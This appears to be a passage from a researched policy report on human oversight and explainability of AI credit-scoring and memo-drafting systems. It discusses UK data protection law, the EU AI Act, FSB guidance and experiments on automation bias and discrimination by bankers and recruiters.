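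According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, an institution should assess the transparency and explainability of a third party's AI and plan for unexpected behaviour before adopting it. Credit decisions call for stricter scrutiny and controls, while basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm.

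Singapore's earlier review of practice, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), describes models built from a series of decision trees as explainable because one can extract the relative importance of each input. This is a low bar for explainability, since such a ranking explains only the model as a whole, not individual decisions.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final sound practices on 15 October 2026. The FSB's activities create no legal obligations, as its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states on its opening page. The final report warns that "less explainable models can undermine transparency", as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει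 κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB recommends that banks choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or consider compensating controls, and that they adapt transparency to each audience.

The "or" has a similar effect to the proposed waiver, but this summary does not include the condition that the opaque model must perform better. The FSB also makes the intensity of human oversight depend partly on how explainable a system is. This is circular, because the bank relies more on a reviewer when a model is harder to explain, but the reviewer needs the explanation to disagree with the model sensibly. Data protection authorities also have doubts about reviewers.

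In its *Response to Consultation*, a reply to the FSB, the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER asks that banks be able to reconstruct a disputed decision by recovering the data, the model, the output, what any human did and who was responsible. Reconstruction depends on records, so it is possible even for a model that nobody can explain. A court could use it to find out whether a reviewer had confirmed a refusal without opening the file.

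### A refused consumer loan

Suppose the invented lender now uses several hundred decision trees, and the applicant with 60% card use is refused again because the credit agency still has an old card limit on file. Under the Basel proposals, this use of a model needs a lot of explanation because the applicant will want reasons. The lender would have to document how it explains individual refusals and show why a simpler model would not be good enough.

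If the lender still fell short, a waiver from its supervisor would be of limited use, because the lender would still owe the applicant accurate reasons under American law. In the EU, a model's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain a decision. A waiver could help a bank that can't fully describe how its model behaves across all its customers, but only if the bank can explain each refusal.

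The proposed safeguards would also do little about the wrong card limit. Validation tests whether the model performs well overall, so a good model will pass even if one file in 200 contains an error like this. A stability test checks that small changes in the data produce only small changes in the result, which can be true even when the data are wrong. Monitoring tracks whether borrowers repay, and this applicant never became a borrower. Only better data governance could catch the mistake, for example through a rule that the lender compares the agency's card limits with applicants' statements when a refusal depends on those limits.

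### A credit memo drafted by a language model

Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a business loan. A language model reads the bakery's accounts and drafts the credit memo, the internal document that sets out the case for and against lending. A loan officer then decides whether to lend. In the draft, sales fell by 12%, but the accounts show a fall of only 2%.

An employee can open the accounts and see that the 12% figure is wrong, so the bank doesn't need to explain why the model wrote it. Finding that explanation would be a research project. *Managing explanations* describes work that partially traces the steps between a single prompt and its answer in one of Anthropic's older models. For a memo, checking the statements against the documents is a better safeguard than explaining the model, and the bank can make checking easier by requiring a page reference for every figure.

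Omissions from the draft are much harder to notice. If the bakery has just won a contract to supply a supermarket and the memo doesn't mention it, the memo will mislead the officer even if every sentence in it is true. Finding the omission requires reading the bakery's file, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

A small number of trial runs will probably miss a rare error. If the model misstates an important figure in one draft out of 100, a bank that runs it ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing the error. The bank needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

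A drafting error can lead the bank to refuse the bakery's loan, so under Singapore's test this work belongs with credit decisions rather than with proofreading emails. Whether it is low-risk is still debatable, since the memo is an internal draft and a person makes the decision. SR 26-2 doesn't cover the language model, so a large American bank could validate the model behind a $2,000 personal loan with some care and rely on its general controls for the one that drafts memos on loans a hundred times larger.

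### Buying opacity with accuracy

One objection to a waiver for better-performing models is that lenders could use accuracy to justify opacity. Suppose the invented lender makes 10,000 loans a year, and the complex model lowers the default rate from 4.0% to 3.6%. That is 40 fewer defaults, which saves the lender 120,000 at a loss of 3,000 each. The calculation leaves out the harm to applicants who get a refusal they can't check or contest.

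Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reply that a ban on such models could prevent banks from managing risk well and serving customers better. This argument has some merit, because a bank with a more accurate model can also approve reliable people it would refuse under a crude formula. An applicant might reasonably prefer an approval from a model nobody understands to a clearly explained refusal. The conditions attached to the waiver also answer part of the objection, if supervisors insist on them.

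How often any model would qualify depends on the size of the accuracy gap, and the evidence on that is poor. *Managing explanations* treats better performance by complex credit models as a possibility and gives no measurement of the gap between them and readable ones. In a footnote, it cites the view of the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better. It also cites work by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues on constraining a model's internal logic during training to improve both its credit forecasts and its readability. If that works, the bank doesn't have to choose between accuracy and readability.

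J.M. García-Maceiras gives a more favorable figure in a monograph attached to AEPROSER's reply, with false negatives in credit scoring falling from about 12% to 5%. But the passage describes a package of changes, including software that reads documents in place of manual data entry, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a more complex model.

Changing only the random seed moved the accuracy of Lin and Wang's 100 credit models by up to 0.007. If a lender trained one complex model and found it 0.005 more accurate than its formula, the difference might therefore be due to luck. The lender could call the complex model "unambiguously" better only if it were more accurate across many seeds and on loans from several periods.

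Lenders could borrow an idea from international guidance for insurers, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, and use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. The lender would make decisions with the traditional model, run the complex one alongside it and compare their forecasts on the same loans. This would measure the gap between the models before any applicant was subject to a decision made by the opaque one. But to learn whether the complex model is right about the applicants the traditional model refuses, who are the ones it might help most, the lender would have to lend to some of them.

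## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Bank supervisors treat human oversight as one of several safeguards for a model that is hard to explain. In data protection law, what the reviewer does can also determine whether the applicant has special rights, because the strongest rights apply only to solely automated decisions. The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

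### The British version of Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the British version with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, and describes the change as one from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

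A British lender can now rely on its legitimate interests, a general ground for using personal data, to automate a decision, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract, that the applicant consented or that a law authorises it. The Austrian authority stopped KSV1870 from scoring a man without his consent because none of the EU exceptions covered the agency. A British agency could at least argue that it had a legitimate interest. The Act allows solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, only under narrow conditions.

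In return, the firm must provide four safeguards whenever a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect:

- information about the decision;
- a way for the person to make representations;
- human intervention;
- a way to contest the decision.

These articles require none of the four from a lender whose reviewers are meaningfully involved, so lenders have a reason to describe even a token reviewer's involvement as meaningful.

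The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Credit scoring is profiling, so heavy reliance on a score presumably makes it harder to show that a person was meaningfully involved.

Under the same part of the Act, a decision by the intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an employee could have rejected it, even if that employee never rejects any. Parliament chose different words for lenders, which suggests that an opportunity to intervene is not enough in their case.

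According to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, one legislator wanted the Act to require reviewers to have the training and authority to correct decisions. The new articles contain no such requirement, but they let the government, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating whether particular kinds of cases have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to specify whether quickly clicking "confirm" counts.

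### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
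- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, output, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the firm applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as meaningful human involvement. The firm should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

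In one ICO example, a bank's software uses a customer's spending and repayment history to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO considers this decision solely automated. In another example, a manager reviews data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. The ICO does not state how thorough the manager's review has to be, which a lender with hurried reviewers would want to know.

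The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as shop software that rejects a type of payment card the shop does not accept. A lender would have a weak argument that its pass mark of 600 is such a rule, because the system has to evaluate the applicant to calculate the score before it can apply the pass mark. The ICO also lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with a significant effect.

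Human *involvement* comes before the decision and determines whether the safeguards apply. Human *intervention* is one of those safeguards, a review that the applicant can request afterwards. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO expects much the same authority and training for both. A reviewer who intervenes should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the applicant.

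The ICO suggests that someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified. An applicant whose file wrongly shows 60% card use instead of 30% could then find the mistake and send a card statement, and the reviewer could approve the loan. The lender must respond to a request within a month, or within three if the request is complex or the person has made several.

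All of this is still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, and the ICO planned to publish the final version over the summer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. Until then, a lender that disagrees with the criteria is disputing only the regulator's draft interpretation.

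Firms seem to overstate the part their employees play in decisions. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The regulator also looked at recruitment, where many employers described their software as supporting decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the software often made the decisions without meaningful human involvement.

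On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest recent penalty, a fine of 824,990,000 euros for Uber, whose software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority found no meaningful human involvement, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Uber has appealed. The fine, almost 2% of Uber's turnover according to Mills & Reeve, shows that authorities will punish this breach severely. The case is less useful for judging how much a reviewer has to do, because the authority found that Uber's software made the decisions by itself.

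### Design and staffing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, here the lender. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". For credit scoring, these duties begin in December 2027.

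Both duties are necessary because either firm can undo the other's work. A vendor might build an "override" button that the lender forbids its staff to use. Or a lender might give its staff full authority, but the vendor's screen shows them only a score.

The British test determines whether a decision is solely automated and so whether the applicant gets the safeguards. The AI Act's duties apply to a high-risk system even when a person makes the final decision, but they do not entitle the applicant to a review. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a lender can fulfil these duties and still take a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because the court in SCHUFA looked at how much the final decision depended on the score, not at the employee's formal powers.

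### Why awareness is a weak duty

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14's duty to enable awareness of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. During drafting, the European Parliament warned that AI may lead people to trust it more than their own judgement, that a human in the loop is not always a workable corrective, and that experiments had shown a system can gain more autonomy than its intended supporting role allows. The final preamble omits this warning.

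Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will think a notice is enough to meet the duty. A vendor could just add a line to the screen such as "Remember that the score may be wrong". But people also over-rely on machines because they are tired, have too many cases or do not expect to be held accountable for the result. A reviewer with 200 files to finish in a day can know about automation bias and still confirm refusals without reading the files.

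The lender controls the workload, the training and the working conditions, and the provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that a court could read Article 26 together with Article 14 and extend the duty on automation bias to the lender for the causes it controls. This reading makes sense, since otherwise the firm that sets the daily quota would have no explicit duty to deal with the quota's effects.

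They also argue that a provider must do more than issue a warning. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so in their view someone has to assess whether the warning worked.

Proving a breach would be hard because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the score. Psychologists usually detect the bias through experiments, but re-enacting a lender's review process for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what the firm told its reviewers about the bias and check the time recorded for each decision for signs of inattention.

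Suppose a lender's log shows that one employee confirmed 400 refusals in 40 minutes, or six seconds each. Nobody can read a credit file that quickly, so the log is strong evidence that the employee did not consider the cases, and it casts serious doubt on the lender's claim of meaningful involvement. The log does not show the reason, which may be that the employee trusted the score too much, or distrusted it but was afraid to miss the quota. The British test is easier to enforce because it depends on what the reviewer could do and did, not on what they were aware of.

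An authority also needs to know what the correct decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who accepts the result may have been swayed by the system, or may have judged the process fair for other reasons. The wrong card limit is easier to judge because anyone can put 30% into the invented lender's formula and see that the applicant should have passed.

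A provider that wants to be safe under Article 14 could also overcorrect, designing its system to make reviewers so distrustful that they override sound approvals and refusals. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but expect little support for requiring it everywhere because of the cost.

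### Three reviewers

The invented lender employs three reviewers. Dora may change any decision but confirms every refusal within seconds. Emil may correct errors in the data, after which the model calculates a new score, but he may not override the result. Farah reads the file and records her own decision before she sees the score.

Dora fails the British test because she does not take the data into account. The ICO has held a similar view since at least 2019, when it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Agreement alone would not prove much, since a careful reviewer of a good model might also confirm nearly every refusal. The few seconds Dora spends on each case are stronger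 evidence that she does not assess the output.

Dora's oversight may satisfy the AI Act on paper. She has the authority, the lender has trained her and the vendor's screen warns her about automation bias. A regulator would have to use the log to argue that her oversight is not effective, and then establish whether the screen, the quota or Dora is at fault.

**Emil** is harder to classify. He can help the applicant with the wrong card limit, because changing 60% to 30% raises the score from 540 to 600. But he could do nothing for someone whose data are correct and who has just inherited enough money to repay the loan. He probably fails the British test, because he has no discretion to alter the decision and feeding corrected data to the model looks much like the data entry that the ICO treats as insufficient. He would also be inadequate as the reviewer after a complaint, since the ICO expects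 that person to consider new evidence and be able to change the result.

Under the AI Act, the lender is mainly responsible for Emil's problem. The vendor may have built a system that allows overrides, but the lender has not given Emil the authority that Article 26 requires. The lender could reply that "necessary" authority depends on the task and that Emil's task is to correct data, but then it would have no one who can disregard a wrong score.

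Farah clearly passes the British test if her decision stands, because she makes it before seeing the score and so cannot be biased by it. But suppose the lender requires both her approval and a favourable score. If she approves the applicant but the score of 540 leads to a refusal, she has had no influence on the outcome, and the refusal is arguably solely automated. If she refuses someone who scores 650, the decision is hers. The ICO's criteria apply to each decision, so the same reviewer can be meaningfully involved in one refusal and not in the next.

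Farah oversees the model only if she compares its score with her own judgement afterwards. If she does, she may be better placed than Dora to notice a mistake. The AI Act exempts from high-risk status some systems that check a completed human assessment and are not meant to influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because people can over-rely on a system that is only supposed to support them, and because the provider judges whether its own system qualifies. A credit-scoring system is unlikely to qualify, however, because a system on the Act's high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

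Farah may also refuse an applicant by mistake, without relying on the model, because the file wrongly shows 60% card use. That applicant can still ask for a copy of the data and have the error corrected, but only applicants whom Dora refuses get the four safeguards under Article 22C. British law thus gives more help to people whose files nobody read. This is defensible if real reviewers make fewer mistakes, which is an empirical question. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive avoids the problem by allowing consumers to request human intervention in either case.

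### Accountability or a person in the loop

Some financial officials doubt that reviewing individual decisions is the right goal. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider it more important to retain overall accountability. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech on AI and financial stability on 29 June, published as *Agents of change* (2026). According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, and added that better governance and accountability frameworks may be needed.

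Breeden was discussing autonomous agents in areas such as trading and payments, where software can act far faster than anyone could check, but part of the argument also applies to credit. The lender pays Dora a salary, yet she protects nobody, and her signature makes it look as if someone is in control. Because she sees one file at a time, she may never notice that the lender refuses so many people with old card limits on file. A senior manager who answers for the whole model has a reason to ask why this happens.

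However, a manager's accountability does not give the refused applicant a loan. The manager may learn in March that the card data were wrong and have the model fixed by June, but someone who needed a car in January has already been refused. Under the ICO's draft, a person must look at the applicant's own case and be able to change the decision. Mills & Reeve draw a similar lesson from the Uber fine, that a human must remain available to people who think an automated system has treated them unfairly.

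The two positions conflict less if the lender reviews cases only on request. The Austrian energy supplier would have needed about 3,000 hours a month to check every application. If, say, 3% of applicants asked for a review, it would need about 90. That is manageable, but people who do not ask get no review and depend on someone being accountable for the whole system. The ICO links individual reviews to oversight of the system by advising firms to monitor review results, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

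Officials also still see a role for human review. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists human oversight and accountability among its sound practices, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group on generative AI lists a human in the loop alongside adversarial testing and documented decisions. The case for individual review is much stronger for credit refusals, where one decision can matter a great deal to one person and there is time to reconsider it, than for an agent making thousands of payments.

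### Oversight as a set of tasks

"Human oversight" can mean anything from Dora's click to an annual audit. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to define it specifically enough for a firm to assign the work. They describe it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Someone must monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and oversight succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe. They warn that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

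They divide the work into at least three layers. The table applies these to the invented lender.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A reviewer | A single refusal and the data behind it | Correct the card limit or approve the loan |
| Systemic | The team that runs the model | Errors and reversals across many refusals | Retrain the model or change the data source |
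| Compliance | A compliance officer | Whether reviews meet legal and contractual duties | Require changes to the process |

This division separates accountability from individual review, so a lender can see which job it has left unfilled. Emil can serve as a data checker in the real-time layer, provided that somebody else in that layer can override the model. The framework does not show how many reviewers a lender needs or whether the arrangement works. Gaube and colleagues treat the conditions for effective oversight as an open research question.

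Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, examined how people experience overseeing AI in real time. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science checked how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from the workshops and from research on satisfying work, including that reviewers need to know their responsibilities and understand how the system decides.

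The short time limit probably contributed to the frustration, and the participants' preference does not show how many errors they would catch. Still, the result is awkward for the ICO, whose criteria count any case that no reviewer considers as solely automated. A lender could follow the participants' preference and send reviewers only the refusals within, say, 30 points of the pass mark. Under the British Act it would then have to treat all the other refusals as solely automated and offer those applicants the four safeguards. They would include the applicant with the wrong card limit, who was 60 points short.

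## The European Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters

The legal tests require a reviewer to consider the case and be able to change the outcome. Experiments can test whether this improves the outcome. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes one run in 2023 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In it, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. Some had advice from a fair system, some from a biased one, and some had no advice. The researchers wanted to know whether people would correct the biased system's advice and accept the fair system's.

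### Real applicants and small stakes

To avoid deceiving anyone with invented candidates, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the hiring part, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four single-digit numbers as possible, and they got 61 sums right on average. For the lending part, they played a trust game, a standard economics experiment. Each applicant learned that a banker might lend them 100 points, that a project would turn these into 300, and that they could then send back any amount from nothing to 300. On average they sent back 108.

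The researchers used these results to train four models made of many decision trees, a fair one and a biased one for each task. All four used age, education, income and an "interview" score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The biased models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For the fair models, the researchers first tried software that corrects for bias, but they could not protect both characteristics at once, so they left out gender and nationality. This reduced accuracy in lending from 92% to 85%.

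The 705 bankers and 706 recruiters each chose between two applicants 12 times. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The control group of 460 got no advice, while 474 people got advice from the fair system and 477 from the biased one. The systems graded each characteristic, and the applicant overall, on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses. The researchers derived the grades with LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case. They also told the people who got advice how their system worked, and warned users of the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

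Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had sent back. Recruiters earned four points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Every 100 points was worth 4.30 euros. Bankers made 4.40 euros on average and recruiters 6.00 euros, on top of a fee for taking part.

### How much the advice counted

The table shows how well the applicants performed whom the professionals chose, and how well those performed whom the systems recommended.

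| | Lending: points sent back | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without advice | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair system | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with the biased system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the biased system | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice did not improve their results. Always following the biased system would have earned a banker about 10 more points, or 43 cents, and a recruiter 4.9 more sums, or 84 cents. The biased systems were also more profitable to follow than the fair ones, so the pay gave people a small incentive to discriminate.

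The rows for the recommendations may make the systems look better than they are. The professionals chose among the same 528 people the researchers had used to train the models, and the researchers kept no separate group for testing. They acknowledge that the models might do worse with new people.

Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, as would happen if they followed the system in one choice out of ten and chose at random in the rest. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair system more often than the biased one, but found no difference.

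The Commission has summarised this in two ways that seem to conflict. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), overseers "largely ignored AI advice". According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements fit the data, because people followed fair and unfair systems equally little. The 2024 version slightly overstates the finding, because a better grade raised an applicant's chances even after the researchers allowed for the applicant's characteristics. The 2025 version could leave readers thinking that people did what the systems recommended.

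In a conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that the problem was "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias. But the experiment does not show why people rejected the advice. No group got the same advice from a human expert, so people may have distrusted any adviser, not just algorithms. They may also have made little effort over a difference of less than a euro.

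### Who lost out

In the control group, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over a man whose other characteristics were the same, even though 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. Being from the other country lowered an applicant's chance by about 3.5 percentage points, and one step up in income or interview score raised it by about 3 points. All the characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in choices.

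Without advice, the bankers considered income, which the recruiters ignored, and did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age. The preference for women in the control group therefore came from the recruiters.

With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the biased system, it turned into a preference for men, most clearly among male professionals. The biased system also made people less likely to choose Italians. The fair system took no account of nationality, but it did not remove the German participants' bias against Italians. The researchers show the size of these changes only in charts, and the statistical model behind them does not separate bankers from recruiters. So the experiment is weaker evidence that a biased system makes *lenders* discriminate than the overall result suggests.

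The economist T. A. Khan had raised a more worrying possibility, that a fair and accurate system could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man of quality 6, and the employer will choose the man unless the woman is at least 2 better. With an accurate system, the employer sees 7 and 6 and chooses the man. Without it, the employer has to guess, and a guess of 8 and 5 would get the woman the job. The experiment does not support this concern. People who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but their preferences affected their choices about as much with a system as without.

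That also weakens the claim that people accept biased advice mainly when it suits their own prejudice. The Commission's report contradicts itself on this point. It states in one passage that the biased system changed Italians' choices more than Germans', and in the next that it influenced Germans more than Italians to favour Germans.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The bankers reported relying on their system somewhat less than the recruiters did, with averages of about 2.5 and 2.9 on a four-point scale. But reported reliance had no significant relation to how often people followed the advice. Users of the biased system also rated it no less fair than users of the fair system rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them it used gender and nationality. Reviewers' own statements about how they use a credit score are therefore poor evidence of their involvement in a lender's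 decisions, and a log of what they did would be better.

Thirteen of the professionals, nine Italian and four German, later gave interviews of about an hour, and seven of the Italians joined group workshops. They generally put their employer's instructions before their own view of what was fair. One German interviewee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another would depart from a recommendation after speaking to the customer if there was a good justification. Several wanted to be told when they should override a system and whether their past decisions had turned out well. A bank could tell reviewers which loans had gone bad, but it could seldom tell them which refusals had been mistakes.

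Some interviewees thought they were better than the system at seeing how characteristics combine, for instance that a low income means something different at age 20 than at 50. In fact, the models did combine the characteristics, but LIME had turned the result into a separate grade for each. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that their display encouraged this mistake. A reviewer who overrides a score to make up for a weakness the model doesn't have may well make the decision worse.

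The researchers then brought in specialists in AI, ethics and design, and later a group of Commission policymakers. The specialists doubted that leaving gender and nationality out of a model makes it fair, since other data can stand in for them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that firms document, monitor and require reasons for overrides, and that they check both the model's output and the final decisions after human intervention for bias. The second recommendation is sound. The first would discourage overrides if it applied only to them, because people are less likely to correct a machine when doing so takes extra effort. A lender could avoid this by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of confirmed refusals.

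### What a laboratory choice cannot show about a bank

In the trust game every applicant could afford to repay, because the project always tripled the money. A banker who lent to the wrong person had misjudged that person's generosity. Real lenders mostly worry about people who lose their job or take on too much debt, and loan officers have no obvious experience in guessing how generous a stranger will be. The bankers chose no better than at random, but this is weak evidence of how well they judge loans.

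The task also differed from a bank's usual decision, in which each applicant is compared with a pass mark and any number can be accepted or refused. In the experiment, the professionals had to pick one of two people whose overall grades were never more than two steps apart, so many of the choices were close. They had no manager, quota or customer who might complain, and each made only 12 choices without learning how any of them turned out. They could also openly use gender and nationality, which would usually be illegal at a bank.

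The most important difference for refused applicants is that the experiment contained no errors to find. The professionals saw only the six characteristics that the biased systems also used, some of them in broader categories, and could not check a bank statement or telephone anyone. A reviewer helps the applicant with the wrong card limit by noticing information that is not available to the model. The experiment did not test this ability, so its results cannot show that reviewers lack it.

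The comparison between the three groups shows that experienced people's choices reflected a system's bias even when they had been warned that the system discriminated and were free to ignore it. A lender should not expect a similar warning on a reviewer's screen to work better.

### When people follow a wrong recommendation

Other experiments have found people too willing to follow a machine. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because their list of the nine includes one study twice, and the groups they sort the nine into add up to ten. It also gives a small study as much weight as a large one.

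Five of the studies that found the bias gave online workers tasks they had no stake in and often knew nothing about, such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. Three tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the earlier experiments came from participants who had no reason to check.

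That is only partly encouraging for lenders whose reviewers are trained loan officers. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, as loan officers do when they judge whether someone will repay. People also rely on a system more when a case has no clear answer, so lenders that send reviewers only borderline applications are choosing the cases in which reviewers are most likely to defer to the score. A loan officer with 200 files to finish in a day may also have as little reason to check the score as an online worker paid by the task.

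### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

The Commission's experiment could not test this, because everyone who got advice also got an explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche report conflicting results from other studies. Some found that counterfactual explanations made people spend more time on a recommendation and trust the system more, while others found that they only added mental work. More trust is not necessarily an improvement. In an experiment by Bansal and others, people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their answers were no more accurate.

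Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how strongly an AI system was biased, against which ethnic group, and which inputs contributed to the bias. They asked 48 non-experts in the United States to decide whether to grant parole to offenders, using profiles built from real criminal records. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with the system's recommendation and 32 with both the recommendation and the chart.

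The researchers simulated the system, making exactly half of its recommendations right and generating the charts from random numbers. Someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about 50% of the time. Participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time without a chart and 56.6% with one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305). With so few participants, the results are compatible with an effect of the chart anywhere from a two-point rise in agreement to a fall of nearly seven points. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and participants found the version with the chart the hardest to use.

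The title refers to another result. The gap between a participant's accuracy for male and for female offenders averaged 24 points when they decided alone, 17 with a recommendation and 11 with the chart. For black and white offenders the figures were 27, 17 and 11. But with eight decisions, only four concern each sex, so a single mistake moves the accuracy for that sex by 25 points. By luck alone, an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the experiment shrank in almost the same way, so the explanations may have done nothing for fairness. Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of decisions harmless.

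The charts described the system in general, so no one could use them to tell whether a particular recommendation was wrong. A reviewer needs an explanation that can be checked. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task oneself. How a lender writes its explanations can determine whether checking is that easy.

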